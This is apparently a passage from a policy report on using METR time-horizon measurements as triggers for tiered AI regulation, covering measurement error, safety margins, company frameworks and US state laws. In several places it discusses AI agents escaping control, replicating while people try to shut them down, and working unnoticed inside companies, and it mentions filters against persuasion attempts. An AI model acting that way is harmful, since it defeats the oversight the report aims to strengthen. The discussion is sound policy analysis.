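The same data can serve as a small held-out test. A straight line through the first three models, relating general ability to the logarithm of the horizon, predicts 8.8 hours for Opus 4.6. METR measured 12 hours, so the prediction is decent given METR's error bars. But a line based only on release dates predicts 8.3 hours, which is almost as good, so knowing the model's general ability added very little.

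Four models are too few to show that the index is useless, and a larger sample might favour it. The result still shows why an apparently accurate prediction needs to be compared with one based only on release dates.

### Scores on particular hazards

Horizons are most likely to track scores on cybersecurity tests, partly because METR's own suite includes cybersecurity tasks. *How to game the METR plot* reports that most of the suite's tasks that take people between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are either hacking challenges or machine-learning work, and that OpenAI has openly targeted these skills in training its Codex models.

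Horizon measurements include cybersecurity tasks, so a developer that trains heavily on hacking challenges may raise both its models' horizons and their cyber scores. The correlation would be real, but a regulator could learn nothing from it about biological capabilities. Researchers could check how much of it comes from the shared focus on cybersecurity by recalculating horizons without those tasks and comparing the results with cyber scores.

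The evidence for chemical and biological hazards suggests that knowledge rises with general progress while other parts of the danger do not. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months. They measured three things separately:

- how much hazardous knowledge a model showed on multiple-choice questions;
- how well it resisted repeated attempts to talk it into helping;
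- how usable its answers were when it did help.

Knowledge rose within every family. Resistance improved in only some families, and the usability of harmful answers varied by at most 8.6 points. The correlations among the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With only 12 models, a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.86, so the measures could be almost unrelated or closely linked.

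A model's time horizon would probably correlate well with its knowledge scores, since both rise with release date. It would be a poor guide to resistance, which depends largely on what a company chooses to block. Some of the blocking happened outside the model, in filters that stopped up to 78.6% of exchanges for one service. A regulator comparing horizons with hazard scores therefore has to decide whether to test the model with or without its filters. A capable model tested with filters can look harmless, but it could still be dangerous if someone stole it or bypassed the filters.

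Jin and colleagues didn't test long autonomous work. Their AI judge gave scores about 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, so they use its scores only to rank models. Their cybersecurity test covered just three models, too few to estimate a correlation, but knowledge and resistance diverged there too.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a coding model against Meta's risk framework and compares it with other open models of similar ability, which is better than comparing models by release order. The coding model did no better than the others on the chemical and biological tests. If researchers also measured time horizons for such a group, they could see whether a coding model with a longer horizon was any more dangerous in biology.

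### Fields where task length predicts little

A horizon can be a proxy in a new field only if longer tasks there are harder for AI. METR checked this for nine existing benchmarks in 2025 by measuring how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's own suite, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR considered a horizon meaningless for a benchmark if this multiplier was below 1.28 for more than half of the models.

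In tests of video understanding, accuracy was too weakly linked to video length to give a useful time horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so an extrapolated 50% horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes of video. This is probably because a question about a long film may require no more steps than one about a short clip. METR also found that the price of freelance programming jobs didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do them, although a job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes.

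Horizons grew at widely varying rates in the areas where METR could calculate them. They doubled about every three months on competition mathematics and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. METR did not include any dangerous-capability tests. It listed two, on software vulnerabilities and laboratory protocols, as possible future experiments, and placed them sixth of seven in rough order of priority.

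In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide much broader evidence from ordinary work. They gave 41 models text-based tasks from more than 6,000 categories and had experienced workers judge whether a manager would accept the results without edits. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%. On the success curve used earlier (k = 0.845), the same increase would lower the rate from 60% to about 18%.

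Doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by only about 1.08, far below METR's cutoff. Mertens and colleagues could not detect any effect of length in roughly half of the job families. Their average curve implies a 50% horizon of around 100 hours for models released by 2025, when METR's best software horizons were a few hours. A regulator who took that figure literally would place ordinary chatbots above a work-week trigger.

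The true effect of length may be somewhat larger, because workers estimated how long each task takes and errors in those estimates make the curve look flatter. The models produced written answers instead of running a long series of actions. But a beginner who asks a model for advice also gets written answers, so the result is probably a better guide to that hazard than METR's software curve.

Researchers could estimate human times for hazard tests from AI performance instead of timing people on every test. *BRIDGE* (2026) does this for other benchmarks. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models succeed at it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. This would be much cheaper than hiring virologists or hackers, but it can't provide evidence that task length drives the hazard, because longer tasks will be harder for models by construction if the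 hours come from models' scores.

### The reanalysis of 228 tasks

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argue in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that human time is an arbitrary scale of difficulty, even on METR's software tasks. Counting the words in a long passage, for example, takes a person a long time but little thought. They suggest that one could assemble two reasonable sets of simple tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, with GPT-4 succeeding half the time on each.

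Fithian and Drew Nguyen's October 2026 reanalysis tests whether the time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty in METR's suite. It estimates each task's difficulty and each AI system's ability from the systems' successes and failures. It also allows the relationship between human time and difficulty to be a curve instead of METR's straight line.

Human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite, which counts against the claim that the scale is arbitrary. However, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. This affects the four-model example, because GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes falls in that range.

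To check that the bent curve wasn't just fitting noise, the reanalysis repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families and predicted results on them. The bent curve beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

After rescaling, the systems' ability scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart may be showing general software ability in units of hours. That is enough for a regulator who uses the horizon as a proxy, but treating 40 hours as a precondition requires the hours to measure the actual length of tasks that systems can complete.

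Fithian assumes that the tasks represent real work, that the human times are sound, and that a single ability number describes each system well enough. The last assumption may matter most for hazards. If hacking and virology depend on partly separate abilities, no single number can rank models correctly on both. Agreement between METR's old and new data can't settle whether one number is enough because, as Zhao points out, the two public releases share 155 tasks and aren't independent replications.

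### Witkin's criticisms and the replies

Witkin questions the assumptions that the reanalysis does not. His criticism about realism rests partly on METR's own results. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which METR considered closer to real work. He argues that this should have been the headline result. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is out of date, but the gap between tidy and messy tasks still matters for hazards that involve opponents or unclear goals.

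METR largely accepts this point. In its January note, it explains that developers can train on anything a computer can grade. To build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world ability, METR would have to make them more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard.

Witkin also criticises the human timings. He says METR based its times for 97 of its tasks on 286 successful attempts, about three per task, and recruited people mainly through its staff's professional contacts. He calls it unscientific to generalise from such a group to all software engineers. But METR needs only a consistent standard, not the average engineer's time. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the people METR timed had to pass a qualification task in their field and had about five years of relevant experience on average.

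METR paid these people by the hour, which Witkin says rewarded them for working slowly. But METR also paid bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest, so the incentive is less clear than he suggests. Suppose someone earns $100 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average. The success bonus is half the hourly rate times the average time, or $200, and the bonus for the fastest person is $400. Someone who finishes first in three hours earns $900, while someone who succeeds in six hours without being first earns $800. However, someone with no chance of being the fastest would still earn more by taking six hours than four, $800 compared with $600.

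Counting only successful attempts has the opposite effect, making the times too short. Nobody has shown which bias is larger. METR says that adding random errors to the human times barely changed its results. It also argues that even errors correlated with task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much, because the longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But METR acknowledges in its note that most of the longer tasks have estimated times rather than human timings, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

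Witkin concludes that the chart should not change anyone's views. A reader commented on his article in Transformer that METR's comparison across fields had found similar growth outside software engineering. Witkin answered that many of those benchmarks also rely on unrealistic tasks and guesses about how long humans take, and that AI companies train hard for all of them. Shared errors do make the agreement between benchmarks less convincing, and METR warned that many of them lacked human timings. But Witkin grants that the chart is decent evidence of improvement at software engineering, so it should at least slightly change the views of anyone concerned about a hazard that consists mostly of programming.

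How much the criticisms matter depends on how a regulator uses the horizon. If every human time were 1.5 times too long, a measured horizon of 40 hours should be about 27, and the regulator could misjudge whether a model meets a precondition. The ranking of the models and the correlation with hazard scores would not change.

Contamination, where a model has seen a task or its solution in training, can change how models rank by horizon. Witkin reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of METR's original suite, have public solutions. A model that had memorised some of them would have a longer horizon without being better at hacking or biology, and developers may differ in how carefully they remove these tasks and solutions from training data. A regulator could check for this by comparing each model's results on public tasks with its results on private tasks of similar length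 and type. If one developer's models do unusually well on the public tasks, their horizons are too long relative to those of other developers' models.

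## How far below the hazard to set the trigger

If a hazard requires a time horizon of 160 hours, a rule that takes effect at 160 hours will probably be too late. The trigger has to be far enough below 160 hours to allow for measurement error, since a model measured at 150 hours could really be at 300. It also has to allow for ability that the test failed to draw out, growth between tests, the lead of unreleased models over public ones, and the time it takes to install safeguards, which could be months.

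### What goes into the margin

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours, with an interval reaching 55 hours, so the true horizon could plausibly have been 3.4 times the measured one. This ratio varies a lot between models. It was about 2.2 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and, on Lee's figures, 5.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 three months later. Errors tend to grow when a suite has few tasks left that models fail, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the newly enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR also had measured human times for only 5 of that suite's 31 longest tasks.

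Testing more models doesn't average this error away. METR points out that the errors in different models' horizon estimates are highly correlated, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. A suite that understates one model's horizon will probably understate the next one's too.

Evaluators can also underestimate a model because of the tools, time and budget they give it. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Leaving them out raised the model's 50% horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The software around the model mattered more. With OpenAI's own Codex software, on a slightly different set of tasks, METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour, so an evaluator who used only that software would have understated the model's horizon by a factor of almost three.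 Extra tokens helped little beyond 5 million per attempt, although in Lyptus's cyber study a higher limit and a second attempt more than tripled a model's horizon.

Tests before release are also short. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. Eight days into METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results, and METR sent a draft report two days later. Users have much longer to find out what a model can do, and some have very large budgets. OpenAI reports that in October a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agents a day at list prices.

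How much the best horizon grows between tests depends on how often someone measures it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. METR's public tracker doesn't guarantee tests at either interval, because METR may measure a model late or not at all.

Safeguards take time because companies have to build them and find people to run them. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, as the company hired people and moved researchers over from other projects. If a rule bars release until the safeguards are working, the trigger needs less lead time for dangers that begin with release. Such a rule doesn't help with dangers that arise inside the company, such as faster AI research.

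In 2025, METR allowed 60 days for unreleased models. That would have been too short for Anthropic in 2026. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training one of its internal models in July, and METR still described it as unreleased on 5 November, more than three months later. A regulator who can test internal models doesn't need this allowance.

Measuring only public models can also make progress look slower than it is. Counting unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 times. If time horizons followed the same pattern, a doubling time of 3.6 months among public models would fall to about 3.2 months with unreleased models included.

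### The formula and an example

A regulator can combine these allowances in one formula:

trigger = required horizon / (2^(lead time / doubling time) × measurement factor)

The lead time runs from the last test in which a model scores just below the trigger to the day the safeguards work. It could be six months, with three months until the next test and three to install the safeguards. The lead time divided by the doubling time is the number of times the best horizon doubles in that period. The measurement factor is the largest plausible ratio of the true horizon to the measured one.

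Take a required horizon of 160 hours, a lead time of six months, a doubling time of 3.6 months and a measurement factor of 3.4:

trigger = 160 / (2^(6/3.6) × 3.4) = 160 / (3.17 × 3.4) ≈ 15 hours

A model measured at 15 hours could have a true horizon of 50 hours, and six months later its successors could reach 160 hours. If the doubling time is seven months, horizons grow only 1.81-fold over the six-month lead time, and the trigger rises to about 26 hours.

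Further allowances lower both figures. Each row of this table includes all the rows above it.

| Allowance | Trigger, doubling every 3.6 months | Trigger, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 h | 160 h |
| Six months' lead time | 50 h | 88 h |
| Measurement factor of 3.4 | 15 h | 26 h |
| Two more months for unreleased models | 10 h | 21 h |
| 28% for faulty tasks | 8 h | 17 h |

At the faster pace, the trigger for a hazard that requires a work-month is one workday. The measurement factor matters about as much as the pace. With the factor of 5.5 from Opus 4.6, the 15-hour trigger would fall to 9 hours, and with the factor of 2.2 from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it would rise to 23.

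The formula treats the required horizon as known, but an expert's estimate of how long a task takes can easily be wrong by a factor of four. If the hazard really required 40 hours instead of 160, the trigger would have to be under 4 hours. Assuming the worst case for every uncertainty soon makes the trigger so low that it has no bearing on the hazard, and the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. A regulator who has already chosen a cautious required horizon shouldn't add another allowance for the same uncertainty.

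### How fast models pass through the bands

| From | To | Doublings | Time, doubling every 3.6 months | Time, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | workday (8 h) | 3 | 10.8 months | 21 months |
| workday | work-week (40 h) | 2.3 | 8.4 months | 16 months |
| work-week | work-month (160 h) | 2 | 7.2 months | 14 months |

The margin in the example is a factor of 10.8, or 3.4 doublings, and is wider than any of these bands. It covers the whole band from a work-week to a work-month and more than half of the band below it.

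Suppose a regulator ignores this and starts the duties for a work-month hazard when the measured time horizon reaches 40 hours, the bottom of the band just below it. If the measurement is accurate, the best models are then 7.2 months from the hazard. But if the true horizon is 3.4 times the measured one, it is already 136 hours, and the hazard is about 25 days away.

Starting duties only at the edges of bands causes the opposite problem. The regulator would have to round the 15-hour trigger down to an 8-hour workday, which brings the duties forward by another three months. At the slower pace, rounding 26 hours down to 8 brings them forward by a year. It makes more sense to calculate the triggers first and draw the bands around them.

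A low trigger is also easier to measure. METR estimated the longest horizon its 2025 suite could measure by imagining an agent that matched the best result of any agent on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Even that is too generous, because the method picks out lucky runs after the fact. The suite could barely have confirmed a 15-hour horizon and could not have confirmed a 160-hour one.

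### METR's six-month projection

In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR built in a margin by projecting how long the time horizon could become and asking whether a horizon that long would be dangerous, rather than by lowering a trigger.

METR repeatedly resampled its data to get many plausible pairs of a current horizon for the model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. It used each pair to project the horizon forward, starting 60 days before the release in case OpenAI had already been using similar models internally. For every future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most reasonable ways of doing the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its upper bound.

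The formula above gives similar results. The top of METR's interval for the model was 5 hours 50 minutes. Adding seven months of growth (five until April and two for unreleased models) gives about 12 hours if the time horizon doubles every seven months and about 20 hours if it doubles every four.

METR's factor of five would put the trigger for a 160-hour hazard at 32 hours, about twice the 15 hours in the example. The example is stricter because progress has since sped up and the error bars have widened.

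METR's projection covered only OpenAI, and a regulator who applied it to the whole industry would have underestimated the longest horizon. By April 2026, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, with a measured horizon of at least 16 hours, which is above METR's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. The upper end of the model's interval is far above 20 hours. METR had warned that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months, and that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

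METR also changed how it defines the period that an assessment covers. Its GPT-5 assessment covered further improvements up to the size of the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR later noted that defining the period by the resulting improvement is circular, and switched to six months of calendar time. A fixed period is also better for a regulator, because anyone can tell when six months have passed.

### Early warnings in company frameworks

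Stelling and colleagues argue that companies' thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. In the frameworks they compared, which predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used several levels for a hazard, so reaching a lower level gave some warning of a higher one. Google DeepMind mostly used a single critical level, so any warning had to come from the tests.

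Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, planned "early warning" tests for this purpose, aiming to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. By the time Stelling and colleagues compared 12 companies' frameworks, only Anthropic's set intervals in both time and compute. Microsoft promised to test again at least every six months, and the South Korean company Naver every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less for how clearly they committed to regular testing.

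At the current pace, a six-month interval is too long because it uses up the entire lead time in the example before anyone has begun to install safeguards. Allowing three more months to install them would lower the trigger from 15 hours to about 8.

Compute intervals have the advantage of shortening when progress speeds up. Anthropic roughly estimated that two years of progress at the old pace equal a thousandfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take almost five months and a sixfold one just over six. If progress were twice as fast, both times would halve, but a six-month interval would stay the same. Effective compute doesn't capture better agent software, though, which can raise a model's horizon without any new training, so a regulator should require a test when either the compute interval or the calendar interval ends, whichever comes first.

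Some thresholds leave no margin. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Nobody can confirm this until the faster progress has lasted for months, so the company would need a lower trigger to get any warning.

Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year has a similar problem. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez notes that by the time the company reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. It therefore has to notice well in advance that the threshold is near. thezvi reports that the system card for Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, about six weeks before METR put it at 1.9. Part of that rise came from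 adding unreleased models to the data, but a company that relied on the first figure would have had almost no time to prepare. People already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

### Weighing false alarms against late ones

A large margin can make the duties start earlier than they need to. If the measured horizon turns out to be right, the factor of 3.4 will have brought them forward by more than six months at the current pace, and by a year at a seven-month doubling time.

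Naam estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's in-house tasks that was 33 times shorter than the benchmark-based one, and would therefore expect many such false alarms. If the same ratio held for 50% horizons, a model measured at 15 hours would have a horizon of only about 27 minutes on real work. A regulator who finds this convincing should raise the required horizon, because the objection is about how benchmark hours relate to the hazard, not how precisely METR measures them.

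The recent surprises have mostly been in the other direction. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A late alarm can also allow irreversible damage, such as the theft of model weights, whereas a company can drop a security measure that proves unnecessary.

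Where to set the trigger depends on how much worse it is to impose the duties a month late than a month early. If each month late does k times as much harm as each month early, the total expected harm is lowest when the chance of being late is 1 / (k + 1). The table applies this rule to the 160-hour hazard, with six months' lead and a 3.6-month doubling time. It assumes that measurement error is the only uncertainty and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 3.4 as the factor for a 2.5% chance of being late.

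| Cost of a late month compared with an early one | Acceptable chance of being late | Measurement factor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 50% | 1 | 50 h |
| 3 times | 25% | 1.5 | 33 h |
| 9 times | 10% | 2.2 | 23 h |
| 39 times | 2.5% | 3.4 | 15 h |

The 15-hour trigger therefore makes sense only if a month's delay is about 39 times as bad as a month of unnecessary duties. That ratio is plausible if the duty is another round of tests and the hazard could kill thousands, but much less plausible if the duty is to stop training and the hazard is a moderate rise in fraud. A trigger of 33 or even 50 hours would be more reasonable in the second case. The table is also based on the assumption that harm rises steadily with each month, which is wrong for a hazard such as autonomous replication, where a single late month could make the damage permanent.

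False alarms can weaken a rule over time. Anthropic, for example, relaxed its first threshold for autonomous replication after about a year. Stelling and colleagues point out that unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker commitment. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the required horizon, lead time, doubling time and measurement factor with the trigger. If the doubling time then returned to seven months, the trigger would rise from 15 hours to 26, and anyone could check why.

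## Which duties to attach to each band

Each hazard needs a series of duties that start at different points. Light duties, such as another round of tests, can start far below the required horizon, while more burdensome ones, such as a halt to training, should wait for a longer horizon or better evidence. Legislators have already written tiered rules for AI with other triggers, and drafters of a horizon scheme could reuse much of that text.

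### What starts the duties in existing laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on the most advanced AI models. Each covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and adds heavier duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. None uses task length as a trigger. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard.

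The comparison below draws on the full text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and on Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' account of the Illinois law in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | enacted September 2025 | takes effect January 2027 | takes effect January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
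| Summary of risks from internal use | every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | yes |

All three laws require large developers to publish a framework with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A company could therefore adopt horizon bands voluntarily. In New York it would then risk a fine of up to $1 million for a first failure to follow them, and up to $3 million for each later one.

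The laws recognise three kinds of catastrophic risk: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control. They do not include automated AI research. The theft of a model's weights counts as a serious incident only if it leads to death or injury, by which time the thief may have had the model for months. A horizon scheme based on these laws would have to add AI research as a hazard and require companies to report the theft of weights even if no one has been hurt.

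The EU's AI Act gives regulators more scope to use a measure like the time horizon. According to ai-act-law.eu, they can use "indicators and benchmarks" to judge whether a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold (EY, 2025). The Commission's *Recital 111* lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the grounds for designation, and the Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that these factors can be decisive. Autonomy and task length differ, but a long time horizon would be plausible evidence that a model can work autonomously. Providers of designated models have duties such as technical documentation.

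New York may offer the quickest way to introduce horizon readings. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the state's Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. The department could arguably require large developers to report their models' time horizons without a new law.

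### Who carries the duty, and from when

The three state laws put their duties on developers. This works for hazards that a developer can control, such as the theft of model weights, but less well where the deployer, the business that runs the agent, decides which tools it gets and how much it may spend. In Lyptus's cyber study, a higher token limit and a second attempt more than tripled a model's horizon, and a deployer can make both changes without the developer. Developers should therefore test and secure the model, while deployers should limit its permissions and keep records of what it does.

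A revenue threshold is a poor fit for some of these duties. A thief would gain as much from a small company's model as from an equally capable one at a large company, so weight security requirements should depend on the model's capabilities. California's legislature acknowledges in its findings that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which may then require further legislation.

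For automated AI research, and for agents that might escape control inside the company, duties should begin when employees first use a model widely. The state laws require a public report on a new model only when the developer deploys it, which they define as making it available to a third party. Large developers must also send summaries of internal risks to the state, but horizons grow about 1.8-fold in three months at the current pace, so those summaries can quickly become outdated.

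California's law also has criteria for reviewing its definitions each year, which are useful for judging any trigger. Developers should ideally know before training whether the law will cover them, coverage should be simple to determine, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Training compute does well on the first two criteria because a developer plans the training run and can count the operations. A time horizon does badly on both because a developer can only forecast it, and the result depends on the tasks, software and budget. But for released models, a time horizon is easier to verify than training compute, because any evaluator with access can repeat the test, while often only the developer knows how much compute it used.

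The two measures work better together because compute can determine which developers the law covers and horizons can sort their models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, up from a handful today. A regulator supervising 200 models will need a way to choose which to examine first. It should also be able to add smaller models that prove unusually capable, as the European Commission can.

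The deadline for a duty has to match the margin built into its trigger. Illinois gives a newly covered developer 90 days before the audit duty begins, and no developer needs an audit until January 2028, almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. At the current pace, horizons would grow about 30-fold in those 18 months. If a regulator sets a trigger assuming that safeguards take three months to install but gives companies six, models may reach the hazard before the safeguards work. For dangers that begin when a model is released, the simplest deadline is the release date.

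### From notification to prohibition

The lightest duty is notification, which means the developer tells the regulator that a model has reached a band and how it measured this. Notification doesn't prevent any hazard by itself, but it gives the regulator time to prepare and to warn organisations that may need stronger defences. Large developers in New York will have to file a statement every two years, or sooner if its contents change. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about its models' abilities, which could change a lot in two years.

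Hazard-specific tests provide direct evidence of risk, which a time horizon does not. For cyberattacks, a test might involve a complete attack on a defended network. For replication, it might measure how long copies of a model survive while people try to shut them down. For AI research, evaluators would also have to measure the pace of the company's research. Tests reduce harm only if somebody has to act on the results. Stelling and colleagues therefore recommend if-then pairs: if a model reaches a stated level of risk, the company has to reach a stated level of protection, and it should explain in advance why that protection is enough.

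Securing the weights mainly reduces the risks of replication and of cyber or biological misuse, since a thief could remove a model's other safeguards. This work should start early because security takes time to put in place. It doesn't reduce the risks from a company's own use of the model. For an open model, the test results should determine whether the developer may publish the weights.

Monitoring means checking what agents do while they run and stopping them if necessary. It makes cyber misuse by customers harder and reduces the risk that a company's own agents work unnoticed, a possibility METR found plausible in early 2026. Agents work so fast that software has to make the first check. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, recommends logging agents' decisions and handoffs, which would also help investigators work out who was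 responsible for any harm. Developers can't monitor stolen or openly available models that other people run.

An outside audit reduces the risk that a company misjudges or misreports its own safety, whatever the hazard. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of 12 companies' frameworks zero for internal audit, so an outside auditor may often be the only formal check. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars financial ties between auditor and developer and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to be read on its premises.

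Illinois auditors will check whether developers comply with the law, which includes following their own frameworks. A developer with lax thresholds could therefore pass. Under a horizon scheme, auditors should also repeat a sample of the dangerous-capability tests more than once a year, because models improve quickly. New York's original bill also required outside auditors, according to MultiState, but legislators removed the requirement.

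Limits on unsupervised use apply mainly to deployers. A deployer might require a person's approval before an agent moves money, changes access rights or starts copies of itself. Approval reduces harm from the agent's mistakes and makes it harder for the agent to escape control or attack other computers through a legitimate service. It won't stop criminals who run the model themselves. There is little evidence that approval works well in practice, and people who receive hundreds of requests may stop reading them.

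Under a licensing system, a developer would need the regulator's approval to release a model or use it widely. Licensing is most useful for hazards such as replication, where a mistake could be irreversible, because someone other than the developer decides borderline cases. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a covered model without a current disclosure statement, but this requirement is closer to registration because the statement contains no evidence that the model is safe. Interface's April 2025 brief cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires authorisation before a self-driving vehicle goes on the road. No such vehicles were in use on British roads at the time, so the Act offered no evidence about how well authorisation works.

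Prohibition makes sense when tests show that a model could cause a catastrophe and no available safeguard reduces the risk enough. It could be temporary and could apply to any of the hazards. Stelling and colleagues want companies to commit to pausing development or deployment in this situation, but find that most use phrases such as "may consider" and leave unclear who decides. A law should name the person or body that decides and the evidence that would lift the ban. Banning every model above a certain horizon would be simpler, but it would forbid many harmless models. Because horizon measurements are so uncertain, it would also forbid some models whose true horizons are well below the limit.

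### A specimen set of bands

The table below is an illustration with round-number boundaries. A real scheme should first calculate a trigger for each hazard. The table uses 50% horizons on a named task suite and applies to models used inside the company as well as released ones.

A time-horizon reading alone leads only to notification, tests, internal monitoring and audits. The heavier duties depend on the test results. Regulators therefore use the horizon as a screen to decide which models to examine more closely, much as Anthropic used its 2025 checkpoint.

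| Band | Duty | What starts it | Time to comply | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour (1–8 h) | Developer notifies the regulator | reading | two weeks | costs little and shows which models to follow | weak that it prevents harm |
| Workday (8–40 h) | Developer tests for cyberattacks, replication and AI research | reading | before release or within 30 days of wide internal use, then every three months | at about these horizons, AI completed a 20-hour simulated attack and research sped up | good for cyberattacks, fair for AI research, weak for replication |
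| Workday | Developer monitors its own agents | reading | 30 days | agents may already be able to work unnoticed | fair |
| Workday | Developer secures the weights and monitors customers' use | test shows danger | 90 days, and before any release | a thief or customer could misuse the ability | fair, but weak on the exact horizon |
| Work-week (40–160 h) | Outside auditor repeats some tests and checks safeguards | reading | 90 days, then every six months | developers shouldn't decide borderline results alone | weak; Illinois audits have not begun |
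| Work-week | Deployers require approval for consequential actions | test shows danger | before the agent's next use | a long unsupervised task gives errors more time to grow | weak; people may approve without checking |
| Work-month (160 h or more) | Developer needs a licence for release or wide internal use | tests fail to rule out danger | before either begins | a mistake could be irreversible | weak; no comparable AI licence to learn from |
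| Work-month | Developer stops all use outside isolated tests | test shows danger that safeguards can't contain | at once | no lighter duty would be enough | weak; the right horizon is unknown and enforcement abroad is hard |

An unclear test result leads to more tests in bands up to a work-month. In higher bands it counts against the developer, because a model that can do a month of work has more ways to cause harm that a short test would miss. A clearly dangerous result matters at any horizon, so if a model in the workday band fails badly enough, its developer should take on the work-month duties immediately.

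The 90 days for securing the weights match the three months of installation time in the earlier 15-hour example. Biological tests are not included because they need their own trigger.

### Scales based on autonomy

A time horizon measures what an agent can do alone. Some proposals instead classify agents by how much people let them do alone.

| Scale | What it measures | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon bands | length of task the agent can complete | tests and duties for developers |
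| Feng and colleagues | how far the agent works without its user | certificates that set a maximum level |
| Interface | how much control the user keeps | deciding who pays for harm |
| Osogami | consecutive actions without a human | limits on operation |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help, while an observer can only watch and press an emergency off switch. The level is a design decision, so a model with a 40-hour horizon can power a coding assistant that asks before every change, and a much weaker model can run unattended.

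Under this proposal, an independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it without help, then increase the user's involvement until it succeeds often enough. The level therefore depends on both design and ability, so an agent that fails alone gets a lower level whether it has to wait for approval or isn't good enough at the task.

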